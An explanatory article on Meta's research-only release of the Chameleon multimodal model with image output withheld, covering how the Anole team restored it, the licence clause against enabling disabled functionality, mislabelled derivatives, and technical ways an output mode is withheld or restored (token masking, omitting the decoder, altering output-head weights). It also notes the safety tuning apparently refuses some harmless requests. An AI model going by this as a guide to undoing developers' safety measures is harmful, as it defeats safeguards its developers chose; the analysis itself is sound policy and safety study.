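# Research-only releases of safety-tuned multimodal models, and the output modes they withhold

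## How a multimodal model produces text and images, and what Meta released in 2024

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. Each kind of data it can produce is an output mode. Some developers train such a model to refuse harmful requests, then release it for research only and withhold one of the output modes it originally learned. The defining case is Chameleon, a family of models that Meta trained to take in and produce both text and images. On 18 June 2024, Meta published a version that accepts both but produces only text. Within weeks, outside researchers had restored image output in a modified copy called Anole.

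They could do this partly because of how Chameleon makes a picture, which is much the same as how it writes a sentence.

### The basic terms

Models of this kind are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights, that training adjusts gradually. Chameleon has billions of them, and a "7B" model has seven billion. An open-weight model, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define it in the *International AI Safety Report*, is one whose weights the public can download. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it, and a model made by changing the weights is called a derivative model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the stricter term "open source" for models that people may use, study, modify and share for any purpose, though they note some disagreement about the exact definition. Meta published Chameleon under a research-only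 licence, which permits use, modification and sharing only for noncommercial research, so the Tom's Guide headline *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* used the wrong term.

Developers train a model in stages, and the first, pre-training, takes by far the most computing. The technology outlet VentureBeat reported in May 2024 that Meta trained Chameleon on a dataset of 4.4 trillion tokens (the units explained below), using more than five million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, or some 570 years on a single chip. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. Safety tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Someone who downloads the weights can use the trained model without repeating that computing, and needs more only for any fine-tuning they add.

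A language model handles text as tokens: words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Its one task is next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary; the software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The last layer of the model, the output head, gives each possible token *k* a score *z*, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

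$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

During training the developer already has the whole sequence and can check each prediction against the token that really came next. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training drives down as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \log p_{\theta}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *x*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for all the tokens before it, and *θ* for the weights. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the total. At one in a hundred it adds 4.6. Training therefore shifts the weights towards whatever makes the real continuation likely. Nothing in the formula depends on what a token stands for. It could be a syllable or a patch of sky.

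### One image, from pixels to codes and back

Meta built Chameleon on that last fact. Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a dog and asks what breed it is. Hugging Face's *Chameleon* (2024), a documentation page on the site where Meta hosts the weights, gives the sizes involved. The software first shrinks the photograph until its shorter side measures 512 pixels, then crops it to a square. An image tokeniser, a separate network of a type called a VQ-VAE, compresses the square to a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 positions, each covering a patch roughly 16 pixels across. For each patch, the tokeniser computes a list of 256 numbers and replaces it with the nearest of 8,192 standard lists in a codebook. It keeps only the number of the codebook entry, so the photograph becomes a string of 1,024 codes, called image tokens.

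Converting an image into tokens discards much of its detail. Each token is one of 8,192 codes and carries 13 bits, so the whole picture takes up about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with about 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. The tokeniser cannot recover the lost detail later, and *NextFlow* (2026), which presents a recent model of the same broad family, still identifies the tokeniser as the upper limit on the quality of generated pictures.

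Chameleon has a single vocabulary of 65,536 tokens for text and images, and image codes take up an eighth of it. A lookup table gives each code its number in that vocabulary. The 1,024 image tokens go into the sequence where the user put the photograph, with the words of the question before or after them, and one transformer (the network architecture behind most current language models) processes the whole sequence. Lee, Golden and colleagues (2025) count about 1,030 tokens for an image input in *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*. The model can handle 4,096 tokens at a time, enough for three pictures and a page or two of text.

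The model answers the question about the dog by producing text tokens until the answer is complete, and it draws a dog the same way with image tokens. At each of 1,024 steps, the output head scores the tokens in the vocabulary and the software picks an image token, which the next step takes into account along with all the earlier ones. When the grid is full, a decoder (a "detokeniser" in the paper by Lee and colleagues) reverses the tokeniser's work by looking up each code and turning the grid into pixels.

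Chameleon takes much longer to generate an image than a caption. Lee and colleagues at Meta timed it on Nvidia A100 hardware with five samples per task. A caption took 30 steps and about 3 seconds, while an image took 1,024 steps and about 160 seconds. Most of the difference comes from the number of steps. Some comes from a technique that Chameleon uses only for images. The model runs twice at every step, once with the user's prompt and once without, and the software favours the tokens that the prompt makes more likely. The version they timed evidently still had its image output, and it could caption images, answer questions about them and generate new ones without fine-tuning for any one of these tasks.

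The decoder only renders the picture. The transformer's output has already determined whether there is a dog in it, where the dog stands and what is behind the dog.

Researchers still build models this way. *MoETok* (2026) starts from an existing text model, Qwen3.5-4B, adds image tokens to its vocabulary and trains it to predict the next token, whether text or image. *NextFlow* predicts the picture from coarse scales to fine ones instead of filling the grid row by row, the traditional order. It claims to match or beat the speed of diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up in steps. *Understanding Unified VLMs* describes hybrids that keep the shared vocabulary but start with every position blank and fill in the tokens over several rounds.

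### The alternative: a language model that calls an image generator

A chatbot can also make pictures with two models. The language model writes a description, the software passes it to a second model that only draws, and the picture appears in the conversation. ChatGPT relied on a separate image model until March 2025. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's image generation feature gets an upgrade* reported that ChatGPT's language model, GPT-4o, could previously generate and edit only text, and that the new image feature in effect replaced DALL·E 3. OpenAI (2025), in an addendum to GPT-4o's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), describes DALL·E as a diffusion model and its replacement as autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it.

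A hand-off between models is also a convenient place for safety checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that screens each request before it reaches the image generator, and a monitoring model that examines the input text and any input images, then examines the result before the user receives it. These checks are part of a product that OpenAI hosts. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model themselves has no such checks unless they install them.

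A developer who uses two models can release the language model without image generation by withholding the image generator. People who download the language model then have to find or build their own generator. Chameleon has no second model to withhold, apart from the decoder, because the same transformer processes input images and composes new ones, using the same weights. Google's Gemini is somewhere in between. According to VentureBeat, it also turns input images into tokens but uses separate image decoders for generation.

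### What Meta published on 18 June 2024

Meta announced the release, one of six pieces of research it made public that day, in *Sharing new research, models, and datasets from Meta FAIR*, a post from its Fundamental AI Research team. Meta (2024) said it was releasing "key components" of the 7B and 34B Chameleon models under a research-only licence. It described the models as "safety tuned", taking mixed text and images as input and producing only text. "At this time," it wrote, "we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model."

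The larger model is labelled 34B in the release post and the press coverage. On Hugging Face, however, Meta (2024) titled its page "Meta Chameleon 30B", and a copy of the instructions for Meta's code, on Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon* page, also uses 30B. Meta does not explain the discrepancy there. The two labels almost certainly refer to the same model, because the Hugging Face collection holds only two models, according to Meta's *chameleon-7b* page.

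The post mentions the safety tuning but doesn't describe it. Tom's Guide reported that Meta had deliberately raised the public model's safety levels. Hugging Face advises users whose requests are refused to try a more concrete question instead of an open one, which suggests that the tuned model refuses some harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

Meta's explanation for withholding image generation is also brief. Meta wrote that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but recognised "that risks remain", and in the next sentence said it was not releasing image generation. It did not name the risks, distinguish those of images from those of text, or cite tests of either. A reasonable guess is that Meta was thinking of faked photographs of real people, or of sexual images made without consent.

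In the post, Meta also said it hoped that sharing the models would encourage researchers "to design new detection and mitigation strategies" that would help generative modelling research grow responsibly. If Meta meant detecting AI-generated pictures, this is a little odd, because the published version did not produce any to practise on. Meta may have meant detecting harmful requests, or harmful material in the pictures that users put in, which would suit the release better.

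Meta's caution in withholding Chameleon's image output looks specific to images, given what else it announced in the same post. It promised to publish the weights of JASCO, a model that generates music from text, under a noncommercial licence later that month. It also released AudioSeal, a tool that watermarks AI-generated speech so that people can detect it afterwards, under a commercial licence.

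Meta's newsroom version of the announcement, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, does not mention that the released Chameleon models output only text. Its heading describes Chameleon as processing and generating both text and images. It does mention the research-only licence and includes the phrase "key components".

The wording of the limit is slightly misleading. Meta referred to an "image generation model", and Hugging Face's documentation, as late as December 2025, to an "image generation module" that is "not released yet". Both phrases suggest a separate part that Meta could leave out of the download. In a model of this design, the decoder is the only such part, but it is the transformer that composes the image. Meta published the transformer with its image output switched off.

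## What a research-only licence allows and forbids

Meta switched off Chameleon's image output and added a licence clause as a further precaution. To download the model from Meta, users have to accept a licence that forbids them "to enable functionality disabled by Meta". The same licence allows them to modify the model and publish the result, so it is not obvious whether a researcher may restore image output.

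### How a research-only licence differs from other licences

A licence is a permission, usually with conditions. Developers who want to attach as few conditions as possible tend to choose the open-source MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Either one lets a company change a model, sell a product built on it and keep its changes secret. The main condition is that the company preserve the copyright notices. Apache 2.0 also gives users an express licence to the contributors' relevant patents and requires them to mark the files they have changed. Neither licence restricts what people can use the software for.

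Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation, writes licences for creative works, and some developers apply them to model weights. Its noncommercial licence, CC BY-NC, lets people copy and adapt a work if they credit the maker and are not mainly seeking money or commercial advantage. They don't have to be doing research. For example, a hobbyist could use a music model under CC BY-NC to write a song for a friend's wedding, which would be harder to justify under a research-only licence.

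Meta publishes its Llama language models under what it calls a community licence, which lets most companies use them commercially but is not open source. Fortune (2023) reported that the Llama 2 version required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta, and barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other large language models. The user limit affects only a few very large companies, but the ban on improving other models could affect any AI start-up. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) shows that the company was still using this type of licence three months after it released Chameleon, so Chameleon's stricter terms did not mean that Meta had generally stopped allowing commercial use of its models.

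Meta seems to have chosen terms model by model. For JASCO, the music model it announced alongside Chameleon, it chose CC BY-NC for the weights and the MIT licence for the code. It also released a set of code-completion models, trained to predict several tokens at once, on noncommercial research terms like Chameleon's. Those models had no image output to withhold, so Meta evidently also had other reasons for using research-only licences.

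### What Chameleon's users agree to

Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) takes effect when a person clicks "I Accept" or first gets access to the model, whichever comes first. On Hugging Face, Meta asks users for their name, date of birth, country and affiliation, has them tick a box, and gets their location from their IP address. Affiliation is a free-text field, so the form does not by itself keep out people who aren't researchers. By June 2026, Meta's page for the 7B model showed 250,049 downloads in a month, though such counts can include repeated and automated downloads.

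Meta's Chameleon licence looks hurried. Two of its definitions contain a note to insert a link where a web address should be. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, lists the licence file on Meta's Hugging Face page as the source of its copy. A second copy, on the site of the software company Wind River, has the same blanks, so they probably come from Meta. They do little harm, because Section 2 gives the full address of the use policy and nobody could seriously doubt which model "Chameleon" refers to.

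The licence also lists a section 6(c), which does not exist, among the sections that stay in force after it ends. The numbering fits Meta's *Seamless Licensing Agreement* (2023), which covers a family of speech translation models. Meta apparently reused that text, added a section of definitions at the front and forgot to renumber the list.

The most important of those definitions, in section 1, is "Noncommercial Research Uses". It covers noncommercial research "related to research, development, education, processing, or analysis", if the use is "not primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The list is broad, since almost anything one does with a model is processing. But the processing has to be part of a research use, which is still a problem for the hobbyist with the wedding song.

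The rest of the definition closely follows the Creative Commons test for noncommercial use, which depends on a project's main purpose and so permits some incidental commercial benefit. Meta's earlier terms for Seamless were stricter and allowed "no direct or indirect commercial gain" to anyone. Under that wording, a company might have been in breach if its published paper helped it hire an engineer. Meta used the looser test again in its *Code World Model License* (2025), which covers a later research model.

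Section 2 allows people to use, copy, distribute and modify Chameleon and make derivative works from it, free of charge and anywhere in the world, but "solely" for noncommercial research. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must do so under the same agreement and include a copy of it. This resembles "copyleft" licences, which require modified software to stay open source when people distribute it, but here the rule keeps every derivative noncommercial. Users must also acknowledge the licence in their papers and put a notice file in any copies they distribute. Under section 7, users own the changes they make, so a university that modifies the model owns its changes but may not sell the modified model.

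Section 3 prohibits commercial use of the model or anything it produces. A shop therefore can't use product descriptions written by Chameleon, even if the model never leaves an academic's computer. The section also prohibits users from disguising their location "through IP proxying or other methods", so a researcher who leaves a VPN running out of habit could be in breach. Two more clauses cover sanctions and export rules.

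The clause that matters for image output prohibits using "any equipment, device, software, or other means" to get round Meta's security, remove usage restrictions "or other safety measures", or enable functionality that Meta has disabled. Users also may not "permit, assist or cause" anyone else to do so. Publishing instructions could therefore be a breach, even if the person who wrote them never followed them.

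Section 2 also makes a separate use policy part of the agreement, so breaking the policy breaks the licence. Meta's policy for Chameleon forbids uses such as terrorism, child abuse, malware, weapons development, fraud and impersonating people without their consent. More surprisingly, researchers also may not use Chameleon for any decision about health, money, safety or the law, or to create or even "access" adult content. The ban on adult content could affect a team testing whether the model can recognise pornography for a moderation tool.

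The policy forbids defamatory images as well as defamatory text, although Meta published the model with text output only. Meta probably carried the wording over from an earlier policy, since the page ends with the stray line "Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy". Near the end of its list of illegal and abusive uses, the policy repeats the ban on enabling disabled functionality.

### Companies that study the model

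Chameleon's licence does not exclude companies. It lets an employee accept on an employer's behalf, and it restricts what people do with the model, whoever they work for. A carmaker's research lab that tests how well Chameleon describes road scenes and publishes the results is probably within the terms if its main aim is the paper.

The licence limits how the carmaker can use what the lab has learned. The carmaker can't train the software in its cars on Chameleon's descriptions, because section 3 bans commercial use of the model's outputs. Section 3 also bans commercial use of its "results", a word that Meta does not define. If "results" means only what the model produces, the carmaker may use a discovery the lab makes, such as a way of cropping photographs that makes the descriptions more accurate. If it also includes the findings of research on the model, competitors could use the discovery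 once it was published, but the carmaker could not. That would be strange, so the narrower reading is more likely to be right.

A start-up that only wants to evaluate the model is in a weaker position. If four people run Chameleon for a week to see whether it would work in a shopping app, then delete it, they are probably outside the terms from the first day, because they are looking for a product, which is a commercial advantage. This is so even though they earn nothing and could call the week "analysis" or "development", both of which are in the definition. Commercial software often comes with a free trial for this purpose, but Meta's licence has no equivalent. The start-up would be safer evaluating Chameleon as part of a published comparison of models, unless the comparison was mainly an advertisement.

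CircleStone Labs limits its Anima model to "non-commercial and non-production use". The non-production condition is easier for a start-up to apply, because a company generally knows whether a model is running in a live product. Meeting that condition wouldn't be enough to permit the week-long trial, though, since the trial would also have to be non-commercial.

### A university that publishes a version with image output

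*Anole*, by Chern, Su and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a real example of this case. It describes a fine-tuned version of Chameleon that produces images, and their lab put the weights online. Academic work of this kind easily meets the licence's noncommercial requirement, so the remaining question is whether they did something that section 3 forbids.

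There is a respectable defence for fine-tuning Chameleon to produce images. Section 2 gives users the right to modify the model without limiting the kinds of modification, and Meta's definition of Chameleon includes code for fine-tuning, so Meta clearly expected people to fine-tune it. Meta also announced that it was "not releasing" an image generation model, and adding a function that was never released is arguably different from enabling one that was "disabled". Meta does not list the disabled functions, and it did not write the phrase specifically for Chameleon's image output, since the Seamless licence contained it seven months earlier. Californian law, which governs the agreement, resolves any remaining ambiguity against the party that caused it, usually the drafter.

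Meta disabled Chameleon's image generation but published the transformer, which contains most of what that function needs. Chern and colleagues explain that pre-training had in theory already equipped Chameleon to generate images, and that their goal was "to facilitate this ability", which plainly describes enabling a disabled function.

The right to modify does not settle the matter for the university, because Meta grants it "subject to" compliance with the rest of the agreement. A modification that section 3 forbids is therefore not one that section 2 allows. And if the clause does not cover an output mode that the model had learned and Meta deliberately held back, it is hard to think what else in Chameleon it would cover. (Perhaps nothing. Companies often leave clauses in a contract that have no use in the case at hand.)

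Meta has the slightly better argument, though much depends on how it stopped the images. "Disabled" is the right word if Meta's software blocked the image tokens so that the model could never output them, but "not released" is more accurate if Meta only left out the decoder. A university that had trained Chameleon to speak would have a much easier case, because Chameleon never had speech output for Meta to disable.

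Meta has since dropped the clause from at least one of its research licences. Neither the Code World Model terms of August 2025 nor the attached use policy includes the clause or the ban on removing safety measures. If Meta withheld an output mode from a model under those terms, noncommercial researchers could restore it without breaking any specific prohibition, as long as they followed the rest of the policy. The clause remains in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which applies to models that most companies may use commercially.

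### What Meta could enforce

To enforce its licence, Meta needs a legal right against the person who breached it, most obviously under contract. Someone who fills in Meta's form and ticks the box has agreed to the terms, and US courts routinely enforce agreements that people accept with a click. But a person who downloads a copy from another page may never have seen the terms. Meta's licence treats access to the model as acceptance, but courts are much less willing to bind people who had no notice of the terms.

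Copyright would reach further, because it applies to anyone who copies a protected work, even if they have agreed to nothing. Lawyers dispute whether it protects weights at all. US copyright law requires a human author, but a training program calculated Chameleon's billions of weights, and no human chose any one of them. Those who favour protection reply that people designed the program, selected the data and adjusted the training until they were satisfied with the result. They also compare weights to compiled software, which has copyright protection even though a machine produced its final form. But a compiler translates a program that somebody wrote, and a model's weights have no such original text behind them.

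Meta has a stronger copyright claim to the code and documentation it published with Chameleon than to the weights, because people wrote the code and documentation. But this gives Meta little control over the model, because Hugging Face's software library can run the weights without Meta's code.

The *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered Meta's first LLaMA model, granted rights under "Meta's copyright interests". The Seamless and Chameleon licences instead refer to Meta's "intellectual property or other rights". The broader phrase would still mean something if a court decided that nobody owned copyright in weights. Meta may have chosen it for that reason, or may simply have used a more general template.

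If copyright does cover the weights, the way the licence is written helps Meta. US courts distinguish between limits on the permission a licence grants and separate promises the user makes in return for it. Copying beyond the permission is copyright infringement, while breaking a separate promise is usually only a breach of contract, for which the remedies tend to be weaker. Phrases such as "subject to" and "solely" make it easier to argue that Chameleon's restrictions limit the permission.

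If copyright does not cover the weights, Meta must rely mainly on contract, which may also fail. Some US courts have refused to enforce contracts that in effect recreate copyright over material that federal law leaves unprotected. A ban on copying would be most vulnerable to this objection, while a promise not to enable a particular function looks less like copyright and might survive.

Meta might not achieve much by suing over Anole, even if it won. It gave Chameleon away, so it would struggle to prove that a university's pictures had cost it money. It would probably want a court to order the modified model taken down. Under the licence, disputes go to Californian courts, but the people who made Anole work in Shanghai, so Meta might need a Chinese court to act on a Californian judgment. By then, people elsewhere would have copies. A complaint to the site hosting the weights would be faster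 and much cheaper, and is probably the remedy that matters most for most developers.

### How the terms get lost

The rule that derivatives must keep the same terms depends on everyone in the chain passing them on. After Meta released Chameleon, the Anole team's lab, GAIR, uploaded its modified version to Hugging Face as *Anole-7b-v0.1*, with a licence file. The user leloy then posted a copy, *Anole-7b-v0.1-hf*, converted to work with Hugging Face's software. This copy has no licence file and is labelled "apache-2.0".

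A start-up searching for commercially usable models could easily find the copy by that label and build a product on it. The label does not make this lawful, because leloy cannot give away rights that belong to Meta. But the start-up never clicked on Meta's form and may not know that Chameleon's terms exist. Meta would have trouble showing that the start-up had agreed to them, and would have to rely on copyright instead. Who owns a model's weights, if anyone does, therefore matters most in practice for people who got the weights from someone other than the original developer.

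leloy's page for this copy was still online in August 2026, about two years after Anole appeared, and showed 2,026 downloads in the previous month. If Meta has ever objected to the copy, the objection has not led to its permanent removal. This doesn't prove that Meta has been indifferent to Anole, since it may have complained privately or decided that a dispute was not worthwhile.

Alpha-VLLM, the group that made another Chameleon derivative, has been inconsistent about Meta's terms. Its image generator, Lumina-mGPT, started from Chameleon's weights. When the group reposted Chameleon itself in a slightly different format, as *Chameleon_7B_mGPT*, it told users to make sure first that they had permission to access Meta's official version. Yet the description file for a compressed copy of its own derivative, *Lumina-mGPT-7B-768-bnb-int4*, contains only the Apache 2.0 label. Meta's licence applies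 to "any derivative works", so fine-tuning Chameleon does not free the result from Meta's terms. The group may have thought that it did, but carelessness is at least as likely, as the uploader supplies the label and can do so in seconds.

These examples show that noncommercial terms can be mislabelled as permitting commercial use without anyone having to break a technical protection. Anyone who relies on the label has no reason to look further. The examples don't establish how often labels are wrong.

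### Training a new model to escape the licence

The Lumina team eventually took the more expensive option of training a successor from scratch, without Chameleon's weights. *Lumina-mGPT 2.0* (Xin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting models, which have two billion and seven billion parameters. The paper lists "Licensing Independence" among their advantages, explaining that the team's earlier model inherited restrictions that limited its use in commercial and other real-world settings.

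They also had technical reasons, which may have mattered more. A model that starts from Chameleon's weights has to keep Chameleon's size, overall design and image tokeniser. The tokeniser was a weak point. Xin and colleagues compressed and rebuilt photographs with six tokenisers and measured how close the results came to the originals. On a standard decibel scale, where higher is better, Chameleon's scored 18.63 and the best scored 22.77, which means Chameleon's squared error was roughly 2.6 times as large. The better tokeniser uses patches half as wide and half as high, so the model has to produce four times as many tokens for the same picture. With their own model, the researchers could choose to accept the extra tokens in return for more accurate images.

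They also hoped to avoid biases that a new model can inherit from an old one, and they wanted to offer the two-billion-parameter version to people with less computing power. Their account does not make clear whether they would have started again for the licence alone.

Avoiding the licence by training a new model takes a well-equipped laboratory. Xin and colleagues give 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips for four to five weeks as an example of the resources involved, or 43,000 to 54,000 chip-hours. That is about one per cent of the computing time Meta used to train Chameleon. Anole needed only about four chip-hours to restore an output mode, which a university with a small cluster can do in an afternoon.

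The new model does not replace everything in Chameleon. Xin and colleagues trained it to predict only image tokens, with text serving as instructions. It can generate and edit pictures and estimate distances from a photograph, but it is not a model for conversation. Someone who wanted Chameleon's ability to discuss a photograph, on commercial terms, would have to find another model or pay for a much longer training run.

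The approach did work for images, though. The weights are online as Alpha-VLLM's *Lumina-mGPT-2.0*, again labelled Apache 2.0, and this time the group did not need Meta's permission to use that licence. The page is also tagged "chameleon", presumably because the new model has much the same architecture. Meta's licence covers the files that Meta distributed, but it does not stop anyone from reading how Chameleon works and building a similar model.

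## Ways to withhold an output mode

A withheld output mode is one that the developer's own model has, or once had, but that the published version does not offer. Developers can withhold a mode by masking tokens in the software, leaving out a component, altering the weights, or never training the published model to use the mode. Whether Meta "disabled" Chameleon's image output or never released it depends on what Meta did to the model and its software. An outsider can remove a mask in minutes, but has to teach the mode from the beginning to a model that never learned it.

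### Refusals and content restrictions

The public version of Chameleon won't produce a picture, whether the user asks for a teapot or a lighthouse, because its developer withheld image output. A model that refuses a request could produce what the user wants but declines, usually because safety tuning has taught it to decline requests of that sort. Rewording the request sometimes gets around a refusal, but it can't restore an output mode that the developer has successfully withheld.

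A content restriction limits what a model's pictures can show, for example by ruling out explicit images. To apply it, the developer needs a way to judge each request or finished picture, perhaps a second model that acts as a filter. That method will get some borderline cases wrong. Withholding the whole mode requires no such judgement, but it blocks harmless images, such as a picture of a teapot, along with forged photographs.

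Text and image output overlap slightly. A model that produces only text can still write SVG, a text format that describes a drawing as lines and shapes, and a web browser will display the result. The public Chameleon may therefore be able to draw a crude teapot, though it is unlikely to look like a photograph. Meta withheld a different ability, which is composing pictures from image tokens.

Many models accept images as input but have never generated them. Chern and colleagues list several open examples, including LLaVA, in their survey of earlier work. The developers of these models did not withhold image output, because they had no version that could produce it.

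### Masking tokens in the inference code

Masking happens in the inference code, the software that runs a trained model. After the output head has scored the tokens and before the code picks one, the code replaces the scores of unwanted tokens with minus infinity, or with a number low enough to have the same effect.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, two for text and one for an image, with scores of 2, 1 and 3. The softmax formula gives the first text token a probability of

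$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{3}} = \frac{7.39}{30.19} \approx 0.24$$

and the image token, which has the highest score, a probability of 0.67. If the code masks the image token, its term in the sum becomes zero, and the first text token's probability rises to

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+0} = \frac{7.39}{10.11} \approx 0.73$$

| Token | Score | Probability | Masked score | Probability after masking |
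|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text token | 2 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Second text token | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Image token | 3 | 0.67 | −∞ | 0 |

The first text token is still e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely as the second, so the mask does not change their relative probability. It also leaves the network's weights unchanged. The network still computes a score of 3 for the image token at this step, and the code then discards it.

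Masking is a routine part of running a model like Chameleon, even with image output on. Without it, the model could put a word in the middle of a picture. A copy of the inference code on Hugging Face, which carries Meta's copyright notice and includes changes by the Anole team, has one setting for text and another for images. While the model is writing text, the code masks everything except text tokens, the token that ends the answer and, if the image setting is on, the token that opens an image. When the model picks that opening token, the code switches to a second routine that allows only image tokens. After 1,024 of them, the code forces the closing token by setting every other score to minus infinity, then returns to text.

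The code also prevents the model from starting an image that it has no room to finish. An image takes 1,026 positions, including the opening and closing tokens, and the sequence holds at most 4,096, so the code masks the opening token from position 3,070 onwards.

One setting therefore turns image output off or back on in this code. Turning it off removes one token from the list that the model can choose from as it writes. The 8,192 image codes were never on that list. If a developer had also deleted the image routine, a programmer would have to write a new one, but the routine in this copy has fewer than a hundred lines.

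A developer who relies on masking alone still publishes everything needed to generate images. The transformer, the image rows of the output head and the decoder are all in the files, so anyone who downloads them can restore image output by editing the code that applies the mask. Users of a hosted chatbot can't make that edit.

### Leaving out a component

The obvious component to leave out of Chameleon is the image decoder. Without it, the transformer can still generate an image, but only as a list of 1,024 code numbers that users can't view as a picture.

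A decoder from another model won't work as a replacement, because each decoder is tied to a particular codebook. A number that stands for a patch of grass in one codebook might stand for part of an ear in another. An outsider would have to find or train a decoder for Chameleon's own codebook.

Training a replacement image decoder is a fairly ordinary project, because Meta could not withhold the rest of the tokeniser. Chameleon needs the encoder and the codebook to take in images, so any version with image input has to include both. An outsider can run a large collection of photographs through the encoder, get 1,024 codes for each, and train a new network to reconstruct the photographs from the codes. The original photographs are the training targets, so nobody has to write captions, and the training doesn't involve the transformer.

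However, the new decoder might be worse than the original. According to Georgia Tech's lecture slides *L15 Chameleon*, Chameleon's tokeniser had extra training objectives for faces and salient objects. Someone who left those out would probably get poorer faces. If the developer's main concern is faked photographs of real people, withholding the decoder might therefore help a little, at least until somebody trains a good one and puts it online.

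Leaving out a component is a much stronger measure when a chatbot relies on a separate image generator, because the missing component is what composes the picture. An outsider can attach a different generator, but this does not restore the developer's own image output.

### Altering the weights that serve the mode

A developer can also damage or remove the weights that produce image tokens. In Chameleon, these are easy to locate. The transformer ends each step with a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, and the output head holds another list of 4,096 numbers, *w*ₖ, for each token *k*. The token's score comes from multiplying the two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results:

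$$z_k = w_k \cdot h$$

With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the output head has about 268 million weights. The rows for the 8,192 image codes contain about 33.6 million of them, about half of one per cent of the 7B model. Hugging Face's configuration for Chameleon keeps the output head separate from the input embedding table, so a developer could wipe the head's image rows and the model could still accept pictures.

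One way to withhold image output is to delete the image rows from the output head, which can then score only the other 57,344 tokens. Another is to set those rows to zero, but the developer then still needs a mask. Each image token gets a score of exactly zero whatever the prompt, and zero is not an especially low score. Since *e*⁰ is 1, the 8,192 image tokens together add 8,192 to the softmax sum, as much as a single text token with a score of about 9. Without a mask, random image codes will turn up in the middle of sentences unless the likely words score well above that.

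The gentler method is to fine-tune the model further on examples in which every answer is text, even when the user asked for a picture. At each step, training pushes down the score of every wrong token in proportion to its current probability. In the three-token example, if the right answer is the first text token, the push is 0.67 on the image token and 0.09 on the second text token. The push on the image token shrinks as that token becomes less likely.

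Fine-tuning of this kind teaches a model not to start an image. It is less likely to remove the model's ability to continue one, because the training examples never require it to predict the next patch of a partly finished image. The fine-tuning may still disrupt that ability by accident, since the same transformer processes all the tokens.

To remove the ability more thoroughly, the developer would have to change the transformer itself. But the transformer uses the same weights to understand images, and Meta wanted to publish a model that could do that. Deeper changes are more likely to damage the abilities the developer wants to release.

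After any of these changes, the published files still contain a transformer trained on images. To restore image output, an outsider needs images, computing time and some skill in fine-tuning, and how much of each depends on how extensive the damage is. Anole trained only the image rows of Chameleon's output head, which was enough to make the model generate images.

### Never training the mode

A developer can give the published model image input without ever teaching it to produce images. Chameleon's training counts the model's errors at every position in the sequence. If the developer counts only the positions that hold text, a set *T*, the quantity to drive down becomes

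$$\mathcal{L}_{T} = -\sum_{i \in T} \log p_{\theta}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The image tokens stay in the sequence, and the model still uses them to predict the words that follow. It can learn to describe a dog this way, but training never rewards it for predicting the next patch of a dog image. The published files therefore contain no hidden ability to generate images, although they do contain a good deal of knowledge about what images look like.

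Training a model without image output counts as withholding only if the developer also has a version that can produce images. That developer has to pay for two models, or at least for separate training after the two diverge. Pre-training is expensive, so a laboratory is unlikely to repeat it for a free research release. Developers who decide against image output before training begins save that money, but they can't use the mode themselves either.

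An outsider who wants images from such a model has to add an output mode instead of restoring one. This means collecting a large set of captioned images and training the model to predict image tokens, which it has only ever taken as input. *MoETok* added image tokens to an existing text model, which shows that this is possible. But it is a substantial research project, and a group with the resources for it could build its own image generator without the published model.

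### What Meta did to Chameleon

Meta did not use the last of these methods. It trained Chameleon to produce images and published models from the same family, and Chern and colleagues could hardly have restored image output so easily in a model that had never learned it. It is harder to establish which of the other three methods Meta used. *Lumina-mGPT* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the Lumina team's earlier image generator, describes image generation as absent from the public version of Chameleon but does not explain how Meta withheld it.

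Meta released Chameleon in two forms. It emailed a download link to people who asked for access, and they ran the files with Meta's own inference code. It also put the models on Hugging Face, whose Transformers library has separate code for running them. Something missing from one version could therefore be present in the other.

The sources disagree about the image decoder. In *Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user asked how to test the quality of the tokeniser's reconstructions. An unsigned reply said that Meta had not released the decoder and that "a different lab" had trained one. This fits Hugging Face's documentation, which describes the image generation module as unreleased.

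The Lumina team, however, told users that the Transformers version of Chameleon lacks the decoder and directed them to download "the original VQ-VAE weights" provided by Meta, according to setup instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Lumina-mGPT* page. That advice makes sense only if Meta's own download contained the decoder.

The Lumina team is more likely to be right, because its image generator needed a working decoder. The unsigned reply may have confused two things. The other laboratory was probably the one behind Anole. If so, the reply misdescribed its work, because Chern and colleagues report training part of the output head and do not mention training a decoder. They also write that most of their inference code came from Meta's. The user leloy, who converted Anole for Transformers, noted that the converted copy worked only with a modified branch of the library. So the gap was at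 least partly in Hugging Face's software.

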